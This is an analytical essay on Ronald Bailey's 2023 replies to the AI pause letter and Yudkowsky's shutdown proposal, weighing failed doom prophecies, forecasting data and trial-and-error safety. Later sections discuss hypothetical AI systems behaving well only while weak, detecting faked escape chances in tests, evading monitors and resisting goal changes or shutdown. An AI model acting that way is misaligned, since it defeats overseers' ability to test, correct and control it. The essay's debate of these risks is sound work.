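# Ronald Bailey's response to the 2023 AI pause letter and to Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown

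## What did the pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay ask for, and how did Bailey reply?

In 2023 the American science journalist Ronald Bailey wrote two short columns against halting the development of the most powerful AI systems. He was answering two proposals that both reached a wide public on 29 March that year. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, had gathered signatures for an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had written about the dangers of AI for some twenty years, argued in a TIME essay that the pause was too little and called for an indefinite worldwide halt.

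Bailey joined the libertarian magazine Reason in 1997 and is its science correspondent. By 2023, he had been arguing against forecasts of disaster for thirty years. According to his Reason biography, he published *Ecoscam: The False Prophets of Ecological Apocalypse* in 1993 and *The End of Doom*, also on the environment, in 2015.

The reference point in that dispute was GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 14 March (Fortune, 2023). GPT-4 could take in text and images and answer in text. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in a large body of text, then tuned it with human feedback. In its announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI reported that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while the previous model had scored around the bottom 10%. It also acknowledged that GPT-4 invented facts and made reasoning errors, and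 that some abilities of new models remained hard to predict.

### The pause letter

The letter is dated 22 March 2023. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others, and the other signatories first heard of it when asked to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May there were 27,565.

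The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the long computation in which a model learns from data, so the request applied to making new models, not to using existing ones. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange that quickly, the signatories said, governments should impose a moratorium, a halt enforced by law.

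The letter said its proposal did "not mean a pause on AI development in general", only a step back from the race towards ever larger and less predictable models. It called for research to continue, with the aim of making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to understand. Two days after the letter became news, the Future of Life Institute's staff added in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the request affected only a very small pool of developers able to train such models. Because the letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4", they suggested measuring the amount of computation in a training run and pausing runs above some threshold.

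The pause letter asked labs and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, open to outside audit, that would make any system built under them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers set up regulators for AI, track large concentrations of computing power, make someone liable for the harm AI causes, and pay for safety research. The Future of Life Institute admitted that nobody could do all this in six months. Its staff hoped a pause would get competing companies to coordinate and would build political will for the rest. The letter offered the pause as a beginning, though the pause looks feeble as a complete safety plan.

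### The TIME essay

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter, although Nate Soares, the executive director of his institute, did. In TIME he wrote that he respected the signatories and that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that they were "asking for too little" to solve the problem. They had written about AI with "human-competitive" intelligence, while Yudkowsky was worried about the next stage, superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks.

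Yudkowsky argued that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI under present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He said that nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about human beings, and that a superintelligence that didn't care about them would use them as raw material for its own ends. He also warned that a lab might build one without noticing. He thought the safety problem could easily take thirty years or more to solve, and that researchers would have to succeed on what he called the first critical try, because after a failure nobody would be alive to try again.

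Yudkowsky called for all new large training runs to stop, everywhere and indefinitely, with no exemption for governments or militaries. He wanted the owners of large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to shut them down. He said governments should cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and keep lowering the cap as better algorithms achieve the same results with less computation. They should also track every GPU sold and immediately make international agreements to keep the banned training from moving abroad. He considered one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and never on text from the internet, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters.

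Yudkowsky's proposals for enforcement drew the most attention. He wrote that if intelligence services found a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, the countries inside it should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* shows how some journalists interpreted this. Its writer reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that carried on with the research.

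Yudkowsky had not proposed nuclear strikes, as he clarified on 31 March in an addendum to the TIME essay. He meant a conventional attack on the data centre, which the allies should carry out even if the target country had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. His clarification matches the original wording, which described allies "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange", not to start one. Accepting that risk is still an extraordinary thing to ask of any government, and Yudkowsky agreed. He noted that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and the precedent he offered was Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. He did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

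In another addendum, a day earlier, Yudkowsky had scolded the libertarians who called his proposal "violence". He wrote that every law ultimately rests on force, and that he had been frank about the force in his proposal so that honest critics could argue it wasn't justified. Bailey never made that argument, although he was a columnist at a libertarian magazine.

### The two columns

Bailey's first reply, the column *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* (Bailey, 2023), appeared on Reason's website on 30 March. It discussed the pause letter but did not mention the TIME essay, which was a day old and which he may not have read.

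The signatories wanted nobody to develop powerful AI until people were confident that its effects would be good. Bailey took this to mean that developers would need almost perfect knowledge of the future, and he spent most of his March column arguing that humans are terrible at predicting it. He cited a series of predicted catastrophes that never happened, along with less dire forecasts that also failed, such as moon colonies in the 1970s and mass unemployment from microelectronics. He acknowledged that GPT-4 was impressive but said it was not a superintelligence. He thought the sensible course was OpenAI's trial-and-error approach of releasing weaker systems, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it.

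Bailey made two new points in his three-sentence closing paragraph. He argued that a moratorium would delay the benefits of AI for a doubtful gain in safety, and that China would probably not join one, which would leave development to laboratories under an authoritarian government. This paragraph is nearly all the support he gave for the headline's claim that a pause "Won't Work Anyway".

*Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023) appeared in Reason's July 2023 issue and went online on 22 June. Bailey reused much of the earlier text but moved the failed prophecies to the front, with names and dates added, and gave Yudkowsky a few sentences. He replaced both points from the old closing paragraph with a quotation from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who held that it was too early to regulate AI. Bailey wrote "He's right" after the quotation and ended the column there.

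| Argument or topic | March column | July column |
|---|---|---|
| Past predictions of catastrophe failed | Yes, without the forecasters' names | Yes, with names and dates |
| Tamer technological forecasts failed too | Yes | No |
| The signatories demand near-perfect foresight | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 is not a superintelligence | Yes | Yes, adding that it reasons only when prompted |
| OpenAI is right to learn by trial and error | Yes | Yes |
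| Wider access to AI brings better research | Yes | No |
| A moratorium delays benefits | Yes | No |
| China would not take part | Yes | No |
| Yudkowsky's worldwide halt | No | Yes, briefly |
| Hanson: too early to regulate | No | Yes |

Oddly, Bailey dropped his point about China in the July column, where he took on the proposal to which it most applied. A six-month pause among a few labs might work without China, but an indefinite worldwide halt could not, and Yudkowsky had said in the essay how he would deal with countries that stayed out. Bailey's case in that column rests on poor foresight and on trial and error, and he doesn't address whether a halt would last or what its downsides would be.

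The Hanson quotation at the end of Bailey's reply comes from a debate in Reason's May 2023 issue on the motion that government should regulate AI. Hanson took the negative side, and Bailey, in *Debate*, took the affirmative. Bailey supported a moratorium on government use of real-time facial recognition and endorsed a United Nations report that called for halting such systems until states could ensure that the systems would not violate human rights. The two positions are compatible, since a libertarian can want to restrain the police and leave software companies alone. But the sentence Bailey endorsed in July, that "now is not the time to regulate A.I.", makes no exception for the police, and it goes further than what he had argued in the same magazine two months before.

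### Bailey's quotations and their originals

Bailey mostly copied the words correctly. The problems are in what he put around them and what he left out.

In his July column, Bailey made the small mistake of dating the letter 23 March instead of 22 March, the date given in Reason's *Is It Time To Hit 'Pause' on Artificial Intelligence Research?*, which announced a debate between Hanson and the investor Jaan Tallinn. In his March column, he wrote that the letter called for a moratorium by "U.S. and European governments". The signatories had written only "governments", and one of them, Yi Zeng, was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This error matters more than the date because it makes the signatories seem to have forgotten China, the subject of Bailey's next sentence.

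The headline of Bailey's March column refers to an "A.I. 'Pause'" and that of his July column to a pause on "A.I. Research," though an editor may have written both. But Bailey did not tell readers in either column that the signatories had expressly exempted AI development in general, or that they wanted research on existing systems to continue.

Bailey's charge that the Future of Life Institute's letter requires perfect foresight depends on a sentence he quoted accurately, in which the signatories ask for confidence that the effects of powerful AI "will be positive and their risks will be manageable". He left out the next sentence, where they say that the confidence required should grow with the size of a system's possible effects. That is a much milder standard than perfect foresight. Bailey could have made a stronger case by quoting "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" from later in the letter.

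In both columns Bailey relied on *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had published in February 2023. In July Bailey wrote that for Altman "stopping altogether is not on the table", and offered as evidence a remark that the best decisions "will depend on the path the technology takes". Altman made that remark after listing questions about what AI systems may do, bias and lost jobs, and was not discussing a halt. Elsewhere in the statement he did reject a halt, on the ground that society neither could nor should stop the technology "forever", so Bailey described his position roughly correctly but cited the wrong passage. Altman's objection to stopping "forever" answers Yudkowsky, but it hardly answers the pause letter, which asked for six months. The letter had cited the same statement in support of a pause. Altman had written that the most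 advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and the letter replied, "That point is now." Bailey left this passage out of both columns.

Yudkowsky fared worst in Bailey's reply, which introduced him with two consecutive quotations, "We need to shut it all down" and "If we actually do this, we are all going to die." In that order, "this" seems to mean the shutdown, as if Yudkowsky had said that closing the data centres would kill everyone. The first quotation comes from the headline of the TIME essay. The second comes from the middle of the essay, before any of the demands, where "this" means building a superhuman AI. It ends a paragraph on how far AI's abilities have run ahead of anyone's understanding of it.

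A careful reader can work out what Yudkowsky must have meant, but the next sentence is harder to interpret correctly. Bailey wrote that if "any entity" violates the moratorium, Yudkowsky advises people to bomb its data centre. Yudkowsky was describing a country outside the agreement, and he asked governments to "be willing" to strike, which is the wording of a threat one hopes never to carry out. Later in the column, Bailey reported the fear that a superintelligence might escape human control. But he left out Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that nobody could correct such a mistake afterwards, which is a direct objection to the trial and error that Bailey was recommending.

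## Do failed predictions of doom count against warnings about AI?

Most of Bailey's case rests on the failed prophecies that open his July column. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People are bad at predicting the future, and especially bad at predicting catastrophes.
2. Warnings about AI are predictions of catastrophe.
3. So people should take those warnings, as Bailey put it, "with a grain of salt".
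4. The signatories of the pause letter would let developers build powerful AI only if they can foresee its effects, and by the first step nobody can.

For the first step he offered four cases, which hold up unevenly against their sources.

### The four prophecies

Of Bailey's four doomsayers, only the philosopher Bertrand Russell put odds on human extinction. In Playboy's *Bertrand Russell* (1963), an interview from the months after the Cuban missile crisis, he said the odds were "about three to one against survival" to the end of the century. An earlier prediction of his had already failed. In October 1961 he had warned a rally in Trafalgar Square that it would take luck for even one person there to survive another twelve months. When the interviewer began by pointing out that the year had passed, Russell answered that "we have been extremely lucky so far". He also called the population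 problem "rather exaggerated", though worry about it made the second of Bailey's doomsayers famous.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, regardless of any crash programmes. Famines killed people in that decade, but far fewer than he predicted.

The third forecast comes second-hand from Senator Gaylord Nelson, a founder of Earth Day, who reported in 1970 that S. Dillon Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, expected 75 to 80 percent of animal species to be extinct "in 25 years". That wording survives in *Predictions from Earth Day 1970*, a list on a forum for airline pilots, which is a weak source. *The Extinction Crisis* reprints a similar collection from Reason, but its blogger could not find the originals online either. Still, the forecast would be wrong under any plausible correction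 to the wording.

Bailey got the fourth case wrong. In July he wrote that the petroleum geologist Colin Campbell had predicted in 2002 that oil production would peak around 2022, with consequences up to "the extinction of homo sapiens". In March Bailey had attached the same words to a peak in 2006. The words come from a 2002 interview that Ruppert (2004) reprinted in *Peak Oil*, and the interview supports neither date. Campbell said the peak was "imminent" and a physical shortage was about twenty years off, so 2022 was his date for the shortage. Campbell (2002) suggested in his own paper, *Peak Oil*, that 2000 might turn out to have been the peak, and also wrote, "let us not be too alarmist".

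The correction helps Bailey. A peak in oil production shows only in hindsight, so in 2023 nobody could have been sure that oil had not peaked the year before, but it clearly had not peaked in 2000. In *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998), Campbell and Laherrère had also expected conventional oil production to start declining "probably within 10 years." A critic complained in *Petroleum resources pessimism debunked in Hubbert model and Hubbert modelers' assessment* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2003) that such forecasters kept moving the peak later, and that Campbell had raised his estimate of all recoverable oil from 1.575 trillion barrels in 1989 to 1.95 trillion in 2002.

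### How much a failed prophecy proves

Russell put a number on his forecast, so we can calculate how much its failure should count against him. His odds of three to one against survival gave humanity a 25% chance. Suppose a rival in 1963 had given humanity a 95% chance of reaching the year 2000. The rival would have rated the actual outcome 3.8 times as likely as Russell did (0.95 divided by 0.25). Someone who had found the two equally credible should now favour the rival by 3.8 to 1, which gives the rival about a 79% chance of being right. Russell loses a lot of credibility, but there is still about one chance in five that he had the odds right and the world got lucky. Someone who had started out favouring Russell by nine to one would still give him about a 70% chance of being right.

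Failed predictions count for more as they accumulate. If four independent forecasters had each given survival a 25% chance and each been wrong, the evidence would favor the optimists by about 200 to 1. Bailey lists four failed predictions, but they don't support this calculation, because Ehrlich and Ripley were not predicting the end of humanity, Campbell said only "possibly", and Bailey chose all four because they had failed.

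A correct forecast of extinction would also leave nobody to record its success, so the history of such forecasts would consist entirely of failures even if the forecasters had been excellent. This excuses only Russell on the list, since many people survive famines and oil shortages and can report them. People survive near misses too, and these are better evidence about the odds Russell gave than survival alone. He had one in mind when he spoke, the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October.

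The psychiatrist Scott Alexander criticized this way of picking examples in 2024 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, though he was answering a social-media thread about old fears of coffee, not Bailey. Alexander pointed out that people had worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the tensions that led to the First World War. To use false alarms as evidence against warnings about AI, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubted that anyone could do the count. He added that an example is almost worthless as evidence if the person offering it went looking for it. That objection would apply to Bailey, who had been collecting failed prophecies for thirty years.

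Alexander found the same fault on his own side. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who advised on the pause letter, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. That anecdote is no better as evidence about superintelligence than the coffee example.

Some warnings fail because people act on them. Bertrand Russell certainly wanted his to fail this way. He cabled Khrushchev during the Cuban crisis, and Playboy described the reply as the first public sign that the Soviet leader would avoid rash action. It is unclear how much the cable mattered. Ehrlich can't use this defence, because he said that crash programmes would not help. Campbell's case is more awkward for people who issue warnings. In October 2000 he forecast soaring prices and imminent shortage, and sixteen months later he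 had to explain that a recession had cut demand. That happened without anyone needing to heed Campbell, which fits Bailey's view that the world adjusts without such warnings.

Other warnings are merely early. In an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), Alexander imagined a doctor who warns a patient against taking 100 milligrams of an untested drug. The patient takes it and is fine. If the doctor keeps warning as the dose goes up, he will be wrong every time until the dose that does harm, and by then the patient will have stopped listening. From outside, a crank who keeps postponing his predicted disaster looks exactly the same. But the doctor has an independent reason to expect that some dose will be dangerous, because that is true of nearly every drug. Whether AI has a similar threshold is disputed, and counting past warnings doesn't help settle it.

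### If nobody can predict, who is reassured?

Another problem with Bailey's first step is that poor foresight makes reassurance as unreliable as alarm. Alexander made this point in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a 2023 Astral Codex Ten post replying to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee what a technology as radical as AI will do, and that society should therefore go ahead with it. Alexander called the inference from "we have no idea" to "it'll be fine" the safe uncertainty fallacy. He wrote that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile alien starship approaching, nobody would be calmed by hearing that the aliens' intentions were completely unknown.

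Bailey expected mistakes and wanted people to correct them along the way, so he did not go as far as saying "it'll be fine". After saying that humans are "really, really terrible at foresight", he ended his March column by forecasting that a moratorium would do little for safety and that China would not join. Those may be good forecasts, but he can't consistently make them while dismissing other people's on the ground that forecasting doesn't work.

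Cowen's defenders, and Bailey's, might appeal to base rates, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. Humanity has made a great many inventions, and none has wiped it out. Alexander replied that one could just as well count how often a more intelligent species of human-like ape has replaced its predecessor, which gives a rate near 100%. He called this trading of comparisons "reference class tennis", a term from the forum LessWrong. He weighed the particular arguments instead and estimated a 33% chance that AI would kill everyone. A forecast like that is harder to refute than Russell's, because if humanity survives, the outcome will favor a rival who gave survival a 95% chance over Alexander by only 1.4 to 1.

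### How forecasters have done on AI

Since Bailey wrote, researchers have been able to check the first step of his argument on AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They refined their forecasts in teams, with prizes for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the two groups' median estimates were 12% and 2.13%.

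This gives Bailey weak support at most. The superforecasters had the better forecasting record and were less afraid, but they still rated extinction through AI about five times as likely as extinction through nuclear war. Both groups also gave extinction such low probabilities that even reaching 2100 safely would favour the superforecasters' estimate by only 1.03 to 1.

There are also reasons to distrust both medians. According to readers' comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In a separate survey, members of the public gave answers about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. Its research director, Ezra Karger, admitted in *Ezra Karger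 on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Karger also described a follow-up with 22 people, in which the worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. For a wider set of disasters over a thousand years, the figures were 40% and 30%. These sceptics mostly thought the danger was distant rather than imaginary.

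By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they listed the probabilities that each group had given to what AI then actually achieved:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
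| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

So the forecasters predicted too little progress, and the superforecasters made the larger errors. The machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had seen the same thing in forecasting contests that began in 2021. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) disagree about which of Steinhardt's groups did worst, but agree that they all guessed too low. Bailey was right that people predict badly, and he quoted Sam Altman saying that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. He doesn't seem to have considered that the experts might have underestimated progress. His own example from March, the ten million driverless cars that never arrived, shows that forecasters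 have sometimes overestimated it. Faster progress doesn't necessarily mean greater danger, but it leaves less time to find out how dangerous AI is.

The best evidence for Bailey comes from the same scoring exercise, in which individual forecasters, both experts and superforecasters, failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. The institute attributed this to many questions being about unlikely events, which did not happen, or things that change slowly. *Rock is Strong*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, illustrates the appeal of such rules with a night guard at a pillow shop who finds that every noise he investigates is the wind. Anyone who predicts an upheaval should have to overcome that record with an argument about the case at hand. But base rates are only a good starting point. They are not enough when the missed event is the only one that matters, and a rule of no change would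 have done terribly on the four results in the table.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about the risk of extinction, so trusting the most accurate forecasters cannot settle the matter either.

### Does the letter demand "nearly perfect foresight"?

The strictest words in the pause letter are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is the standard of proof in a criminal trial. But the Future of Life Institute added a footnote citing as precedent the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems must not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That is a much weaker requirement, which a car can meet even though people die in crashes. It is hard to say which standard the drafters would have enforced.

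Safety testing also requires a different sort of foresight from prophecy. An engineer who certifies a bridge has to predict how one structure will bear a load, while Campbell was predicting the geology, prices and politics of the whole world. If the signatories had asked only for safety, Bailey's failed prophets would have had little relevance. But they also wanted confidence that the effects of powerful AI "will be positive", and the effects they worried about included propaganda and lost jobs. Nobody can certify such effects in advance, so Bailey's March example of microelectronics, which did not bring the unemployment people expected, is a fair one.

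A year after the letter, the Future of Life Institute argued that developers "do not know what capabilities, or risks" the next generation of AI will have, and gave this as a reason to stop. Bailey had started from much the same uncertainty but concluded that developers should carry on. He and the institute disagree about how bad the first serious mistake could be.

That question is decisive because, on the letter's sliding scale, the confidence required grows with a system's possible effects. Most systems would need little. The signatories gave no formula, but suppose a regulator would accept a 1% chance that a product kills a thousand people, an average of ten deaths. To keep the same average for a system that could kill all eight billion people, the chance could be at most one in 800 million. No one knows how to show that about an AI model, so for such systems Bailey's "nearly perfect"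 is about right. But the superforecasters, the less worried group in the tournament, put the chance of extinction through AI this century at roughly one in 260. That is about three million times the limit in this example, though their figure covers every AI system anyone might build by 2100, not a single model.

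## Can AI be made safe by trial and error?

Bailey's alternative to a pause was trial and error, starting with systems too weak to do great harm. He called this "the usual path to new knowledge and new technologies". With this approach, nobody has to prove in advance that a powerful AI is safe, but it works only if people survive the errors and learn lessons that still apply to the next system.

### Releasing weaker systems first

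Bailey took the plan from Sam Altman's February 2023 statement. Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to deploy "successively more powerful systems" and gain experience running them, because a gradual transition would be better than a sudden one. A gradual transition would give people and institutions time to see the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, adapt the economy and "put regulation in place". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training*, Altman also thought governments should know about training runs above a certain size.

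Altman expected gradual releases to allow time for regulation, among other things. Bailey also supported gradual releases, but he agreed with Hanson that it was too early to regulate AI, and so dropped one of Altman's reasons for them.

Bailey also changed the meaning of Altman's best-known phrase. Altman wanted to release weaker versions to "minimize 'one shot to get it right' scenarios", because he saw a danger that some situations might allow only one attempt. Bailey wrote as if "one shot" were a method that a developer could choose or reject, and praised OpenAI for rejecting it. But if building a superintelligence allows only one attempt, developers cannot choose to have more.

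### Errors too large to recover from

A more fundamental source for Bailey's view is *Searching for Safety* (1988), by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Bailey quoted the book in his May 2024 Reason column, *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, to argue against a bill before the Hawaii legislature. The bill would have created an office to decide which AI tools could reach consumers. It explicitly adopted the precautionary principle, which requires whoever introduces a new technology to first show that it is safe.

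Bailey took this to mean proving that a product "will never ever cause anyone anywhere harm". That overstates the requirement, since the bill referred to a "substantial possible risk", though it also let regulators act on speculative evidence. His main objection came from Wildavsky, who had argued that people can do nothing at all if they must know the outcome before they act. Old dangers then remain, because nobody may try the inventions that would reduce them.

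Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means preventing harm before it happens, with resilience, which means recovering from harm and learning from it. According to the Econlib article that carries his name, resilience depends on wealth, knowledge and other resources that help against problems nobody foresaw. In a broadcast interview with Michael Phillips (*Aaron Wildavsky*), he gave the example of AIDS. Nobody could have prepared a remedy beforehand, but a country with a strong biotechnology industry could start looking for one.

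He did tell Phillips that people should prevent a danger when they know what will happen, how and when it will happen, and what to do about it without making things worse. But he thought trial and error does better most of the time.

Wildavsky's earlier writings go further on irreversible errors. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined a society that felt so fragile that the slightest mistake might spread and cause a catastrophe. It "would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover", they wrote, describing a frame of mind as much as recommending a policy. A year later, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) made a similar allowance as his own view in *Trial Without Error*. Although he was defending nuclear power, he wanted society to guard against the "most likely or most dangerous" evils, since leaving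 everything to resilience would overwhelm it. He also accepted in the 1988 book that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but Bailey's column mentions none of these allowances.

The book's main argument also works only if the whole survives the failure of its parts. The sociologist James Short (1990), reviewing it in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, explained that Wildavsky thought the whole stays safe because its parts take risks. For example, when firms go bankrupt, the economy adapts. Backups also help if the parts fail independently. But an AI able to kill everyone puts the whole at risk in a single trial, and copies of one model are poor backups for each other because they share its faults.

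Wildavsky can't be counted on Yudkowsky's side, though. He wanted to know how likely a disaster was, and he told Phillips that it was foolish to give up large benefits from genetically engineered organisms for fear of something remote that had never happened. He made fun of worries over six parts per quadrillion. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction through AI is far larger than that, but Wildavsky would probably have asked where the number came from. Yudkowsky can't say when or exactly how a superintelligence would kill people, so his warning doesn't meet Wildavsky's conditions for prevention. If Yudkowsky is right about the stakes, superintelligence doesn't meet Wildavsky's conditions for trial and error either.

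In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) suggested what to do in that position. They asked why risky technologies such as nuclear power and toxic chemicals had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They agreed with Wildavsky, whom they thanked for his advice, that people cannot handle complex problems without trial and error. But they thought it was a poor method when a trial exposes the whole world, or when the damage is irreversible or takes years to show. For example, convincing evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to gather.

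They found that American regulators had often acted before errors occurred, by limiting the damage a mistake could do, sometimes assuming the worst when they didn't know the odds, and ordering tests to find faults early. Short similarly objected to Wildavsky's history, arguing that public health had improved partly because active governments went looking for hazards. So the good safety record of modern technology is weaker evidence for Bailey than it seems, because the kind of regulation he opposes is partly responsible for it.

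### Is it too early to write rules?

Bailey's second defence of trial and error was that GPT-4 was not a superintelligence, so people could still learn from its mistakes. He added that nobody could write sensible rules for the mistakes of machines that did not exist yet, a point that comes from Hanson in the May 2023 debate, where Bailey took the other side.

Hanson accepted some rules because people in the same role also face them, such as a rule against AI giving medical advice without enough expertise. He saw no case for regulating AI more heavily than people. He argued that developers test and monitor software closely, and that its failures mostly hurt the firm that sells it and the firm's customers, whereas regulation works best at protecting outsiders. Rules against failure also work best when regulators know what typical failures look like, and in 2023 they had almost no idea.

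Hanson considered the worst case, which he called "foom", in which an AI improves itself so fast that within about an hour it goes from managing one building to being able to conquer the world. He wrote that this was possible but too extreme to worry about much yet. If a firm merely lost control of an AI, he expected something like a military coup, which is bad for one country but not especially bad for the rest. That comparison assumes that there are many AIs of similar strength and that the other owners still control theirs.

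Hanson's remark that regulation itself "usually proceeds by trial and error" is awkward for his argument. If so, regulators who wait for powerful systems will make their beginners' mistakes on them. Someone who believes in learning from small errors ought to want a few small, correctable rules early.

In his half of the debate, Bailey wanted to stop a technology before Americans had much experience with it. He backed a bill by Senator Ed Markey to bar federal agencies from using facial recognition, and warned that without a ban on real-time surveillance the country risked "haplessly drifting into turnkey totalitarianism". Wildavsky's conditions for prevention arguably hold here, because China had already shown how the technology could go wrong when its police used surveillance data to find and question people who protested against Covid lockdowns.

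But the United Nations moratorium he endorsed would require proof of safety in advance, the standard he ridiculed a year later in the Hawaii bill. His libertarian distrust of the police may explain the difference. A better reason to treat surveillance as a special case, regardless of who uses the technology, is that a surveillance state can silence the people who would have corrected the mistake of building it. Yudkowsky similarly argues that superintelligence would leave no one to correct the mistake if it were built.

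### The first critical try

Yudkowsky objects to trial and error because nobody would be left to learn from a failure on the first critical try. In the TIME essay, he asked only for an AI that would not kill literally everyone, not for perfect safety. But he called getting anything right on such a try "an extraordinary ask" in science and engineering.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare, Kraus (2025) quotes their central claim that an AI that researchers can test safely, because no failed test will kill them, is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. On this view, trusting safety methods developed for the first kind of AI to work on the second would be like expecting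 a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth.

The two regimes might differ because a weak AI that wanted to escape human control would gain nothing by trying, so its good behaviour proves little. A stronger AI might be the first to have a real chance of escaping. Researchers can fake such a chance in a test, but a clever enough system might notice, and they can't safely offer it a real one.

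Kraus doubted that the change would be so abrupt. If AI improves in small steps, each generation will resemble the last, and developers can use existing systems to help make the next ones safe. They can also use cheap language models to monitor more capable ones for signs of malice. Kraus suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares may be assuming a sudden jump like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees, which is far from certain.

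Small steps don't remove the problem, because some system will still be the first that could win, but they make it more likely that the system before it had similar, milder faults. Bailey and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether people can learn enough about stronger systems from the faults of weaker ones, and whether they will have time to use what they learn before the stronger ones arrive.

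In Reason's 2026 *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Neil Chilson disputed an earlier step in the argument, Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. He objected that this definition makes every intelligent machine a would-be ruler. Google Maps, for example, predicts a traffic jam but can't clear it. He argued that language models also only predict, and that when companies turn them into agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, engineers use methods they understand to design the parts that set goals and act.

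His other argument sounds more like Wildavsky. He says that an AI that needs experiments to understand the world must run them among markets, societies and ecosystems, whose reactions no one can fully compute, and that those reactions would limit what it could do. This is a fair objection to any scenario in which a superintelligence plans everything perfectly from inside a computer, and it means that an ambitious AI might make mistakes people could notice. But humans have harmed many ecosystems whose reactions they could not predict, so unpredictability may not stop an AI from doing harm either.

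### What Bailey wrote in 2014

Nine years before his columns on the pause, Bailey reviewed the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for Reason, in *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*. Bostrom argued that a superintelligent AI would resist any attempt to change its goals once it was running. If so, Bailey wrote, "we'll get only one chance" to give it the right ones.

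He disagreed with parts of the book. He thought Bostrom had too quickly dismissed the idea of joining human brains to computers, and he doubted that rival countries and companies would ever agree to develop superintelligence for the common good. But he wrote that Bostrom was "most likely right" that nobody could turn a superintelligence off or give it new goals. He also thought Bostrom had made a strong case that surviving it was "the essential task of our age".

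This concedes most of what Yudkowsky needs for his argument. If nobody can switch a machine off or change its goals, nobody can correct a mistake in how it was built. Yet neither of Bailey's 2023 columns mentions the review. In July he mentioned the fear that a superintelligence could escape human control, but he replied only that GPT-4 was not a superintelligence.

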